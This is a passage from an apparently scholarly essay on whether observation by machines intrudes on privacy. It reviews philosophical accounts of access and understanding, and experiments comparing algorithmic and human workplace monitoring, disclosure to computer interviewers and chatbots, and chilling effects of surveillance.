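A photograph can't see anyone, so if these findings are sound, people can feel watched without a watcher. But the findings are far from establishing Calo's conclusion. The last two experiments measured generosity and honesty, which may even have improved, and neither tested whether people get used to a machine that is always in the room. His argument also applies only to machines that people notice. A program that silently scans email has no face, and it doesn't affect people's sense of solitude unless they think about the scanning.

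Calo thinks American privacy law is poorly equipped for this kind of harm because it looks at flows of information and measurable damage. He finds a better model in a New York case about a supposedly haunted house. The court let the buyer cancel the purchase, and the seller could not defend the sale by arguing that poltergeists don't exist. A false belief can spoil a home, and Calo suggests the law could similarly take account of people's discomfort around machines that seem to be watching. He proposes, for example, that a car with an AI "passenger" should come with a warning in the manual.

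He also expected the public's general ease with computers to be fragile. In 2010 most people still thought of a computer as a complex but lifeless device that handled data without interest, and Calo thought they might become uneasy once its processing began to resemble human judgement. Register and colleagues describe a development he gave less attention to, in which people may tell a chatbot more as they build a rapport with it, and companies have an incentive to design for this. They also found research in which people felt uncomfortable and held back, so a human manner doesn't always encourage people to talk. When it does, Calo's imaginary observer becomes an effective way to collect information.

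### Does the software understand?

Register and colleagues use *weak access* to mean merely acquiring personal information, and *strong access* to mean that a subject perceives or understands it. A machine might have strong access itself. If it has only weak access, a person who reads its records could still gain strong access. The machine could also affect people through weak access alone, for example by rejecting a job application that no human sees.

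Macnish argues that only strong access reduces privacy and that automated systems lack the understanding it requires. The second premise is open to challenge because a language model can explain what a letter implies, connect it with another letter and answer questions about its writer. Register and colleagues discuss two candidates for what strong access requires, understanding the meaning of information and having conscious experience, and consider it plausible that at least one of them is enough. If understanding is enough, they think AI agents may achieve strong access relatively soon. If consciousness is needed, they think this is less likely but still possible.

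**Understanding needs a subject.** On this answer, a language model is like Searle in his Chinese room, with a much better rule book but still no understanding. This fits Elliott and Soifer's view that privacy matters because people care how others see them. Register and colleagues mention a related argument, that acquiring information can be good or bad in itself only if the observer is conscious. On this view, if a model infers from a woman's messages that she is pregnant, it has no opinion about it, and she has lost nothing until the model passes the information to a person.

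**Functional understanding is enough.** Kerr defends this answer using an epistemic theory of privacy, on which people have less privacy the more others know about them. He argues that robots and AI systems already form reliable beliefs about people without human involvement, and can act on those beliefs in ways that affect people's opportunities. He thinks this is enough for a loss of privacy, even if the systems aren't conscious. He claims only that such systems can diminish privacy, and leaves it to others to work out when this wrongs anyone. Under Hernández's conditions for a loss of privacy, the information must be true, the observer must believe it, and the belief must have some merit, such as coming from a reliable process. The model's inference about the pregnancy can be true and reliable, so an opponent of Kerr's view would dispute whether the model believes it.

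The photocopier made strong access attractive, but it doesn't help to choose between these answers because it lacks both functional understanding and consciousness. It copies a letter but can't answer a question about it or treat the writer differently because of what it says. Simple devices pose a separate problem for Kerr's answer. A motion sensor reliably detects that somebody is at home and turns on a light in response, but few people would say that it knows anything about them. A functional account needs a threshold for how much a machine must understand about a person before it counts as knowing something about them.

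If Macnish means "understand" in a functional sense, language models make his second premise very hard to maintain. If he means conscious understanding, his second premise may well be true, but his first becomes more controversial, because he has to explain why privacy should depend on whether the observer is conscious. Elliott and Soifer's concern with other people's opinions is probably the best available explanation. It is more convincing for a diary or a bedroom than for a police database, where people mainly worry about what the police will do.

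Evidence about how a system works could settle whether it has functional understanding. Researchers could test whether it keeps a stable picture of a particular person, updates that picture when it learns something new and acts on it. A keyword filter would fail, but an assistant that remembers its users might pass. There is no comparable test for consciousness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that current theory does not justify confidence about whether language models have some profoundly alien form of consciousness, according to *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a commentary on his manifesto. Even a complete account of the machine would not settle which interests privacy protects, because that question is about people.

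Whether machine observation is itself an intrusion matters most in practice when no human can get at the data. Register and colleagues describe the possibility of "accessless" therapy, in which an AI therapist has only weak access and its records are secure from everyone else. On Macnish's view, the patient could confess anything without losing privacy, while on Kerr's, the patient would lose some privacy to the program itself, though perhaps willingly. Both sides agree that the patient's privacy is at risk if the company that runs the therapist can read the conversations or ask the model what its patients have said.

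## Experiments at work: when people prefer the machine and when they resist it

Workplaces are a good setting for testing the intuition about machine observation because researchers can describe two monitoring systems that collect the same data and differ only in whether a person or an algorithm looks at it. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found that people would rather be tracked by an algorithm than by a person. But Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people monitored by an algorithm felt less free, complained more and produced less than people monitored by a person.

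### Choosing the algorithm

Raveendhran and Fast wanted to know why employees had become more willing to accept tracking. A century ago, workers rejected Frederick Taylor's observers, who timed them with stopwatches. In surveys by the research firm Gartner, the share of employees willing to let their employer track personal data rose from 10% in 2015 to 30% in 2018. The two psychologists suspected this was partly because no person was watching, since other studies had found that people told an automated interviewer things they would keep from a human one. They ran five experiments with a total of 3,499 people.

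The first experiment involved 117 undergraduates preparing for jobs in business. They read that a start-up had built an app to help people with standardised tests. The app recorded how long users spent on each question, how often they left the test to browse the web, how many answers they got wrong and how they ranked against other users. In one version an algorithm analysed the data and sent feedback, and in the other an analyst at the company did. The students read that both versions improved performance by 65% and sent feedback by text message, so that neither would seem more effective or more personal. They rated their willingness to use the algorithm's version at 5.10 out of 7 and the analyst's at 3.81. They then had to choose which version would track them during a test later that week, and 79.4% chose the algorithm.

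After the test, 91 students described what the tracking had been like. Among those who believed an algorithm had tracked them, 17% mentioned worries about being judged, compared with 36.4% of those who believed a person was involved. Raveendhran and Fast treat this difference as tentative because the groups were small. This was the only one of the five experiments in which people expected their choice to take effect, so it is the best evidence that people prefer tracking by an algorithm. But the students could not refuse tracking, so the experiment shows which tracker they preferred, not whether they wanted to be tracked.

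In the next experiment, 215 MBA students compared two job offers in the same industry and city, with the same pay and benefits. Both companies required staff to wear a badge that measured time at their desks, face-to-face contact and how much they talked in meetings. At Company A, an algorithm controlled the badge, no person monitored it, and employees received automated reports. At Company B, an analyst in the human resources team did the analysis and gave employees the reports personally. The students rated how likely they were to accept each job on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.54 for Company A and 2.66 for Company B.

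Both ratings are below the middle of the scale, so people found the job unattractive under either kind of monitoring, though less so with the algorithm. When a follow-up study added a company with no monitoring, people preferred it to the other two, and they still preferred the algorithm to the analyst.

In a later experiment in the series, Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,063 American adults to imagine leading a training team at a consulting firm. One group read that the firm did not monitor its staff. The others read that staff wore badges with microphones and motion sensors. Depending on the group, the data went to an algorithm with no human viewer, a stranger at the badge manufacturer or a colleague in human resources.

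| Who analyses the badge data | Liked the situation | Expected motivation (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 82.4% | 5.24 |
| Algorithm only | 47.4% | 4.91 |
| Stranger at the badge company | 40.4% | 4.73 |
| Colleague in human resources | 41.4% | 4.64 |

Removing the human viewer raised the share of people who liked their situation by six or seven percentage points, and removing the monitoring altogether raised it by another 35. The pattern was similar for how far people expected to work for internal reasons, such as enjoying the job. Among the 453 people who disliked being monitored, those tracked by an algorithm were the least inclined to quit (3.96 out of 7, against 4.29 for the stranger and 4.63 for the colleague), though the gap between the algorithm and the stranger could be due to chance.

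People minded the stranger a little more than the algorithm, even though he has no influence over anyone's career. This suggests that they object partly to having a person form an opinion of them, regardless of whether that person has power over them. Elliott and Soifer's account of privacy, on which people care how others see them, would predict this.

### Judgement and autonomy

Raveendhran and Fast's explanation is that people worry less about negative judgement when no human sees the data. They therefore feel freer to act as they choose, which psychologists call a sense of autonomy, and so they accept the tracking. The idea comes from cognitive evaluation theory, a theory of motivation in which the same feedback can feel like useful information or, when a human is watching, like pressure to behave in a certain way.

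The MBA students' answers fit the chain. They expected to worry less about what others thought of them at Company A (3.95 out of 7, against 4.70) and to feel more autonomy there (2.71 against 2.29). But the full chain explains only a small part of their preference. The algorithm raised the job's rating by 0.88 points, and Raveendhran and Fast estimate that 0.11 of this came through judgement and then autonomy. Another 0.32 came through judgement alone, 0.15 through autonomy alone, and 0.30, about a third of the total, through neither. Fear of judgement therefore seems to matter, but the students rated their worry about judgement, their autonomy and the job in a single sitting, so the estimates can't establish which feeling caused which.

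In one experiment, 1,003 adults imagined working in an airline's call centre that offered them an optional smartwatch, which would send feedback twice a day. Some read that the watch tracked their work, including the speed of their calls and their tone of voice, and others that it tracked their health, including heart rate and mood. Willingness to use it averaged 3.81 out of 7 when only an algorithm analysed the data and 3.30 when an analyst saw it. This preference for the algorithm did not differ significantly between work and health data. People also found the algorithm's feedback more trustworthy and less biased (4.56 against 4.20), which explained part of the preference, as did fear of judgement.

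People still expected to feel judged and evaluated when an algorithm tracked them, though somewhat less than when an analyst did. Their ratings on a seven-point scale averaged 5.27 for the algorithm and 5.81 for the analyst.

These experiments measured the effect of assuring people that no human was watching. In two of them, participants read that "no humans view the data", and they had no means or reason to check. Raveendhran and Fast acknowledge that people may believe "rightly or wrongly" that human observers are gone.

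### Resisting the algorithm

Schlund and Zitek started instead from how students reacted when universities used software during the pandemic to watch them take exams at home and report suspicious movements. Students complained, protested and sued. One student quoted in their paper said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". She was afraid that the software would misread her.

Their first study asked 107 American adults who had experienced both kinds of monitoring to describe one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. People remembered feeling less autonomy under AI (2.81 out of 7, against 3.32) and wanting more to resist it (3.54 against 2.93). Resistance meant wanting to criticise the monitoring, game it, avoid it or find an organisation that didn't use it. Using real experiences is a strength, but the occasions could differ in many ways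 besides the monitor. For example, someone might compare exam software with a manager they liked.

Schlund and Zitek had 157 students meet in small groups on Zoom and think of themes for an amusement park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them in real time, and told the others that an AI would. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed". After exactly three minutes, the monitor told each group that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes, inventing attractions for their park.

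When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 30.9% of the students in the AI groups (about 25 of 81) criticised the monitoring, against 6.6% of those watched by the assistant (about 5 of 76). The students in the AI groups also came up with fewer attractions, 6.07 on average against 8.37.

Schlund and Zitek point out a flaw in this comparison. The research assistant left the online room and came back to speak the criticism aloud, whereas the AI account stayed throughout and wrote its message, so the students may have disliked the AI's constant presence or curt text. In a third study, with 117 participants, both monitors appeared as a named account without video, stayed for the whole task and sent the same written message. The gaps shrank but remained. Seven of the 60 people watched by the AI criticised the monitoring, and none of the 57 watched by the assistant did. The AI group averaged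 6.18 attractions, against 7.74 for the assistant group, and also reported less autonomy (3.91 against 4.61).

Schlund and Zitek think autonomy connects these results. People tend to believe algorithms can't take context into account or make allowances. They also overestimate how well other people understand their intentions, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. A student who looks away from the screen to think may trust a teacher to understand why but expect the software to report her, so she feels she has fewer ways to behave safely. People did complain more when they felt less free. But autonomy did not predict how many ideas they produced, so the data don't support this explanation for the drop in output. Schlund and Zitek suggest people may instead have found the AI cold or had trouble concentrating.

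In the fourth study, Schlund and Zitek varied the purpose of the monitoring. They asked 814 adults to imagine selling products by telephone, with either an algorithm or a person analysing a sample of their completed calls. The monitoring was either *evaluative*, meaning the organisation would use the results to judge people and make decisions about them, or *developmental*, meaning it would use them only to give people feedback. When the monitoring was evaluative, people expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person. When it was developmental, they expected about the same autonomy under either, or slightly more under the algorithm. Intentions to quit followed the same pattern more weakly, and the gap under evaluation was only marginally significant.

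*Who's My Manager?*, an earlier paper by Schlund and Zitek (2021), reported experiments in which employees also felt a greater invasion of privacy when AI monitored and evaluated them than when human managers did. The Zoom studies had similar results. This counts against the view that the access account describes ordinary feeling, since on that account the people watched by a human assistant had lost more privacy. Macnish could answer that the participants used "privacy" loosely for a feeling of being controlled, and ratings of autonomy and of privacy invasion did move together in these studies. But a defender of machine observation who accepts this answer can't then appeal to ordinary feeling when it favors the machine.

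### Why the results differ

Schlund and Zitek suggest that purpose explains the difference, because Raveendhran and Fast's trackers mostly gave people feedback for their own use. This is reasonable, but Raveendhran and Fast had already tested it. In their remaining experiment, 1,101 employed Americans imagined managing a training team at a retail firm that tracked its staff with smart badges. Half read that the company would use the data only for their personal development, and the other half read that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions. The results appear below beside those of the telephone sales study.

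| Study and measure (out of 7) | Purpose | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raveendhran and Fast: acceptance of the badge | Feedback only | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| | Company decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Schlund and Zitek: sense of autonomy | Development | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Schlund and Zitek: intention to quit | Development | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| | Evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |

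In the retail experiment, people liked the badge less when it affected decisions, but they preferred the algorithm either way. That preference shrank from 0.47 to 0.32, a change well within what chance would produce. Purpose alone therefore can't explain why the two teams disagree. Different ideas of autonomy can't explain it either, because Schlund and Zitek adapted their autonomy questions from Raveendhran and Fast.

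Comparing what each team changed is more useful. Raveendhran and Fast kept the sensors the same and changed who analysed the data. In their human condition, a machine recorded everything and a person also saw the recordings. Few employees have experienced this, and it sounds worse than either a machine or a boss alone. Schlund and Zitek compared an algorithm with the human evaluator it replaced, a much more familiar figure who watches a group at work or listens to some calls.

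The algorithm's role also differed between the studies. Even when the retail company used the badge data for personnel decisions, the algorithm still sent its reports "directly to you", and the text did not say that it judged anyone. Participants had just read that no humans viewed the data, which is hard to reconcile with a company using the data to decide their careers, so some probably ignored one of the two statements. In the telephone sales study, the analysis served as the evaluation.

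People may therefore dislike two things, being watched by other people and being judged on crude measurements. With a private tracker, nobody else is watching, and crude measurements matter little because the user can correct for them. Schlund and Zitek give the example of a smartwatch that counts steps and misses a bicycle ride. The wearer can ignore the error, but if her insurance discount depended on the watch's data, she would want to be able to tell a person about the ride. This explanation fits both sets of results, including the retail experiment, but it was proposed after the fact, and neither team designed a study to test it.

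Error probably contributes as well. Raveendhran and Fast's participants often read that the product worked, with gains of 65% in test performance or 40% in bonuses. Schlund and Zitek's monitors told every group after three minutes that it had too few ideas, however many it had. One student correctly complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate", since it wasn't assessing anything. The research assistant gave the same unearned criticism, but participants complained much less. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's, and a study won't detect this if its algorithm never makes a mistake.

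Another possible explanation is that people like algorithms in imagination and dislike them in practice, but this fits little beyond the Zoom studies, in which the monitoring felt real. Participants in the telephone sales study only imagined the situation and still felt less free under the algorithm. Students in the test-taking experiment were actually tracked, and they worried less about judgement when they thought an algorithm was doing it. No participant in any of these experiments had a real job at stake or was monitored for more than a short session.

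### What later studies add

Raveendhran and Fast have since found a case in which their effect reverses. *When and why consumers prefer human-free behavior tracking products* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2024) reports four studies, with 2,601 American adults, of products that people buy to track themselves. People rated a sleep tracker and a fitness watch 0.6 to 0.8 points out of 7 more desirable when an algorithm analysed the data than when a human analyst did. In the last study, which described a smart ring and camera for dancers, people who imagined dancing to lose weight preferred the algorithm (4.39 against 3.84), but those who imagined training for a televised competition preferred a human coach, by a larger margin (5.06 against 4.07).

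Both groups read about the same equipment and the same expert coach, so the goal changed the preference. People who expected an audience wanted a knowledgeable person's view even though it meant being judged. Fear of judgement also explained the preference less well than before. In one of the fitness studies it failed to account for the preference, and an unplanned further analysis suggested that the explanation held for women but not for men.

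In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank. They told the volunteers that either a group of people or an AI would rate the messages, and secretly timed the writing. Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages than the typical participant, those expecting an AI rater spent 36 to 40 seconds less on the task, a drop of 12 to 14%. Among the more committed volunteers, the type of rater made no detectable difference. Paying people for quality led them to write for longer but did not remove the effect of expecting an AI rater.

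The volunteers thought the AI was less fair, less transparent and less able to pick out a good message. Doubts about its ability explained much more of the lost effort than doubts about its fairness. The researchers told one group, truthfully, that they had instructed the AI to judge how sympathetic, moving and relatable a message was. These volunteers believed it, but they did not think better of the evaluation or work harder. Schlund and Zitek had collected their results before the public had access to language models, and warned that attitudes might change as software improved. Abel and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2025, using GPT-4 to rate the messages, and the volunteers still had these doubts.

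People whose living depends on such systems have similar doubts. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European workers on online task platforms three times. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance trusted the system less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy, and these attitudes were related to whether they intended to comply, change their behaviour or resist. Trust and perceived fairness suffered most among workers who felt that the system ignored the context of their work, which supports Schlund and Zitek's explanation. Surveillance had a weaker effect on these workers' privacy worries, perhaps because a system that misses the context also seems to know less about them. The survey gives some idea of how real workers feel over time, but it can't show whether they would be happier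 with a human boss because it did not compare them with people under human monitors.

Two experiments measured output. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) paired 488 participants, nearly all students. One member of each pair worked and the other profited from the work. The worker used a mouse to place sliders at the exact middle of a line. Before each of five 90-second rounds, either the partner or an algorithm decided whether to set a minimum output, and a worker who missed the minimum earned nothing. Over the five rounds, workers did better when their partner set a minimum than when the partner left them free. When an algorithm decided, setting a minimum had no effect on performance.

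This is only weak evidence in favour of human bosses. The difference between the two responses just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and there was no significant difference in the planned test, which used only the first round. Workers who faced a minimum produced about the same whoever had set it. The algorithm also chose at random, though the workers did not know this. A partner who sets a minimum sends a message about the worker, and workers probably didn't read one into the algorithm's choice. In a trust game afterwards, workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send the partner any money, whether a person or an algorithm had imposed it, so automating an unpopular decision did not protect the employer from resentment.

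The other experiment, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, was a field study in a real firm. Telling employees that their performance feedback came from an AI offset the value that the AI had created. The effect was smaller among longer-serving employees, and the researchers suggested AI feedback for veterans and feedback from human managers for newcomers. In this firm, AI feedback helped as long as employees weren't told where it came from, which gives an employer a motive not to tell them.

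Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three meta-analyses, published between 2022 and 2025, that found no consistent gain in performance from automated monitoring but did find an effect on stress. Daniel Ravid, who led one of them, told Scientific American that there is "very little evidence" that monitoring employees will in itself increase productivity. These findings weaken the usual justification for monitoring at work, and with it the case for making workers comfortable with being monitored. They don't settle whether people would rather be watched by a machine or a person, and no independent team appears to have repeated either Raveendhran and Fast's experiments or Schlund and Zitek's.

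### Adding a person to the machine

Most of the experiments so far compare an algorithm with a person, but in many real systems software raises flags and a supervisor reviews them. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, tested all three arrangements on a representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults in autumn 2025. They read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a system to detect hazards, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Depending on the group, the monitoring was done by trained human supervisors, AI or both together.

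People thought the worker would be slightly less satisfied with his job under AI than under human supervisors, by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person), and would find the work slightly less meaningful. The differences were larger for privacy and dignity. People rated the AI system 0.44 standard deviations lower than human supervisors for respecting workers' privacy and 0.39 lower for respecting their dignity, although they thought it was just as effective at keeping workers safe.

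Contrary to Nikolova's expectation, keeping a human supervisor alongside the AI did not soften these reactions. The combined system scored 0.43 lower than human supervisors on privacy and 0.37 lower on dignity, almost the same as AI alone.

Her result counts against both explanations. If people mainly minded being seen by a human, the combined system should have scored worst on privacy, because a person sees what the machine detects. If they mainly minded being judged crudely by a machine, adding the supervisor should have helped. Instead, people reacted to the AI and paid little attention to whether a human was also there. This also weakens the claim that people are strongly reassured when no human looks, at least when the familiar alternative is a supervisor on the factory floor.

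The study does not settle the question. Participants rated how a system would treat an imaginary worker, not whether they would accept it themselves, and people can be more protective of others' dignity than of their own data. Only about half of the participants were working. The system was meant for safety rather than private feedback or career decisions, and a supervisor who tells a worker to take a break is not judging them harshly. Nikolova also analysed privacy and dignity as additional outcomes after the main tests.

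### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would take Nikolova's three arrangements into a real workplace and cross them with purpose. A call centre would suit, because the software already records the calls and the sensors would therefore be the same for everyone. The company would randomly assign staff to one of these monitors:

- an algorithm that analyses their calls, with no person looking at the calls or the results;
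- an algorithm whose reports a supervisor reads;
- a supervisor who listens to calls without an algorithm.

Half of each group would get the results as private feedback, and the results would affect the other half's pay. A seventh group would have no monitoring. The assurance that nobody looks would have to be true, and an outside auditor could check it. The company would also need to measure how often each monitor makes mistakes and let workers appeal, so the researchers could tell whether people objected to the algorithm or to its errors.

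The study would need more than ratings. Before it starts, workers could say how much extra pay they would want to move from one arrangement to another, and the company could hold some of them to their answers. Over the next six months or more, the researchers would record output, complaints, appeals and resignations. They would also ask workers several times how judged and how autonomous they feel, because Raveendhran and Fast suspect that people stop noticing who is tracking them once they are used to being tracked.

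The competing explanations predict different results. If people object to being watched by other people, they should prefer the algorithm that nobody oversees, whether or not pay is at stake. If they object to being judged crudely, they should want a supervisor once the results affect pay, and a supervisor who can overrule the algorithm should satisfy them. If both are true, they should prefer the unsupervised algorithm for feedback but not for pay. If Nikolova's respondents are typical, staff should prefer a supervisor without an algorithm in both cases, and adding a supervisor to the algorithm should make little difference.

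An experiment with seven groups would need around 5,500 workers, from one large company or several. Detecting a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups takes about 400 people in each, and detecting that the purpose of the monitoring changes the gap by that amount takes about 800 in each. Earlier studies had far fewer people in each group and mostly looked for larger effects, which may be one reason they disagree.

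The most useful addition to the experiment would be to tell some workers in the unsupervised group, truthfully and after several months, that managers will start reading the reports. Raveendhran and Fast suggest, but did not test, that people would resist an algorithm more if they knew its data would eventually reach their supervisor. If these workers object as strongly as people whose supervisor read the reports from the start, then their earlier acceptance depended on the promise that nobody would look. If they hardly object, then an employer could win acceptance with that promise and later drop it with little resistance.

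## Whether people speak and act more freely before a machine

The workplace experiments mostly asked people how they felt about monitoring, so they leave open whether people who feel more at ease with a machine also say and do more in front of it. Only studies that compare a machine with a human watcher test this directly. Other studies compare people who know they are being watched with people who don't. These can show that monitoring makes people hold back, but not that a human watcher would have made them hold back more.

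### Interviews with a computer

*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, traces to the 1970s the idea that people disclose more to computers. A 1973 study found that patients answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly when a computer asked them. In 1996 Weisband and Kiesler combined the results of many such studies and found the strongest effects for behaviour that was illegal, unethical or stigmatised. They thought computers gave people an "illusion of privacy". People also admit to more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on paper forms that they fill in alone. Respondents were more honest, too, when an interviewer asked each question aloud and they sealed their written answers in an envelope, although they knew that someone would read the answers later. Some of the effect therefore comes from having nobody react at the time, rather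 than from the machine.

Gratch and colleagues wanted to know whether believing that no person was listening was enough to make people speak more freely. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, an American classified advertising site, and had them talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer who nodded, offered sympathy and asked questions such as how easily they slept. The researchers told some participants that Ellie was fully automated, and the others that she was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. In fact, a hidden person controlled Ellie in some interviews from each group, and software controlled her in the rest. Afterwards, the participants filled in questionnaires that measured how much they had feared making a bad impression and how far they presented themselves in a flattering light.

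| Average score (higher means more guarded) | Told "a computer" | Told "a person" | Really a person | Really a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a bad impression | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.19 | 17.95 |
| Flattering self-presentation | 56.29 | 59.76 | 57.68 | 58.38 |

People were less guarded when they believed they were talking to a computer. Whether Ellie was actually automated or run by a hidden operator made no significant difference. The automated version made more mistakes and people found it harder to use, but this did not make them more guarded.

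The effects were modest. Gratch and colleagues reported a gap in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply about half that, and the gap in self-presentation was barely statistically significant. They also excluded 85 people from the analysis, most of them for giving the wrong answer when asked who had controlled Ellie. Excluding people for what they believed after the interview can make randomly assigned groups differ in other ways.

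A journal paper on the same experiment, led by the psychologist Gale Lucas, added some evidence of how people behaved to the questionnaire data on how they felt. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports that people who thought they were alone with a computer showed more intense sadness on their faces. Observers also rated these people as more willing to disclose, according to the paper's abstract, which Hatmaker quotes in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. One participant who had heard about the colleague next door complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

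The experiment's technology is now dated, because Ellie could choose only from a library of prepared questions and replies. But the experiment is still one of the cleanest tests of whether people speak more freely before a machine, since both groups met the same interviewer and differed only in what they were told about the listener.

### The machine heuristic

People may also think that machines are better at keeping secrets. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim call this the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. For *Machine Heuristic* (2019), they had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent, either a machine or a person, which then asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give their details to the machine. However, the type of agent made no difference among people who did not already believe in the rule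 of thumb, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*.

This study did compare a human with a machine, but participants only reported whether they intended to hand over the details. A booking agent also doesn't monitor anyone, so the result is about trust in a recipient of information. That trust seems misplaced, because whoever runs the agent gets the card number whether the agent is a human or a machine. Sundar warned that criminals could exploit people's trust in machines through phishing. He also advised designers that they could increase trust by making it clear that "there is no human in the loop".

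Another older study suggests that people are more cautious around devices that look like surveillance equipment. For *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* (2012), Caine, Šabanović and Carter asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to name someone who might one day care for them. Each participant then prepared a surprise party for this person while imagining that he or she was monitoring them through a wall camera, a stationary robot with a webcam on top, or a similar robot that followed them around. Four of the six people with the wall camera hid what they were doing, for example by blowing up a balloon behind a chair, but only two of the 12 with a robot did.

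Caine and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a robot in the room constantly reminds people that they are being watched. With so few people, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance, although the researchers described it as significant. The study did not compare human and machine watchers, since the imagined watcher was a human caregiver in all three groups. Several participants said they had assumed the caregiver wasn't looking just then. But one said of the robot that followed them, "I paid no attention to it. As if it wasn't there", even though it also carried a camera.

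### Confiding in chatbots

People can tell a language model about anything, whereas Ellie kept to a script. About a quarter of people say they use AI for emotional support, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments with 1,951 participants, people recalled an emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to share it with an AI chatbot or with another participant, who was a stranger. The share choosing the chatbot was 75.5% in the first experiment, 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third.

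On average, participants expected the chatbot to be 1.32 points less judgemental than the stranger and 0.39 points more confidential, but they expected more emotional support from the stranger. Beliefs about judgement predicted their choices better than beliefs about confidentiality did, which agrees with Raveendhran and Fast's finding that fear of judgement matters in workplace tracking. People who chose the stranger did not share the machine heuristic. They thought the stranger would be more confidential than the chatbot and no more judgemental.

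In the second and third experiments, Shi and colleagues ignored these choices and randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, people found the stranger 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, and the chatbot 0.52 points less. People may therefore feel at ease with machines partly because they overestimate how harshly other people will judge them. Of those who had talked to a chatbot, 70.1% said they would choose one for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

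To see whether this lasted, the team worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Before the study, however, more participants preferred a human for talking about personal matters, perhaps because the question did not say that the human would be a stranger and they were thinking of friends or a therapist. All these figures concern whom people choose to confide in, not how much they reveal once they start.

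Smaller studies from 2026 provide more evidence on this, though only from people's own accounts. Participants in a field study of health coaching, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), said they had told the system more than they would comfortably tell other people, including about the death of a relative. One said it was "not an actual person". In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. A few used only text because they found it too easy to get absorbed in a spoken conversation and reveal something by accident. When empathy replaced real help, some people became suspicious of the chatbot's intentions.

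Controlled comparisons are less consistent. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a review of work on conversational interfaces, cites a study in which people disclosed shame more readily to a voice without a body than to a human interviewer or an agent with a body. It also notes conflicting results on whether a stronger social presence encourages or discourages disclosure. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) describes another comparison, in which people talked to a human, a humanoid robot and a voice-only agent, and the topics they chose did not differ significantly. Both results could be true if people raise the same subjects with anyone but go further into the shameful ones with a machine.

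People who confide in chatbots still care about privacy. In the survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive data, yet users share sensitive details in them. Their willingness to share is therefore a poor measure of what they think should happen to the record.

### Holding back

People hold back for at least two reasons. They feel embarrassed when somebody could think less of them, and they fear punishment whenever they are likely to be caught. A machine may reduce the embarrassment, but it may also increase the fear of punishment because it can check everybody.

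*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models how people decide whether to dissent when an authority may punish them. They weigh their wish to dissent against how well the authority can detect dissent, how much it tolerates and how severely it punishes the rest. Better surveillance can make them censor themselves even if the authority becomes no stricter, and in the model it doesn't matter whether a person or a program does the detecting. As a real-life example, the paper cites visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics, which fell significantly and immediately after the Snowden revelations of June 2013.

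The evidence is page visits rather than self-reports, so it shows a chilling effect on conduct. Because the surveillance was largely automated, an assurance that software does most of the looking is evidently not enough to prevent a chill. But the comparison is between more and less awareness of surveillance. Readers may have feared the NSA's analysts as well as its computers, and the figures cannot separate the two fears.

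Two other studies also compare being watched only with not being watched. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, describes his own study, in which some people who became aware that their social media use was being monitored then posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. *Is surveillance changing how we see the world?* (Barratt, 2025) describes the other, by Kiley Seymour and colleagues, in which 54 students pressed a button to show on which side of a screen a face had appeared. Thirty of them saw cameras being set up in their booth and a live feed of it in the next room, while the other 24 had no cameras. The students on camera noticed the faces almost a second sooner, although they believed that being watched had not affected them.

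Seymour's experiment is small and concerns a reflex, so it can't show that surveillance changes what people say. But the students in it were wrong about whether monitoring affected them, which is a reason to be careful with studies that ask people that question.

### When people see what the machine knows

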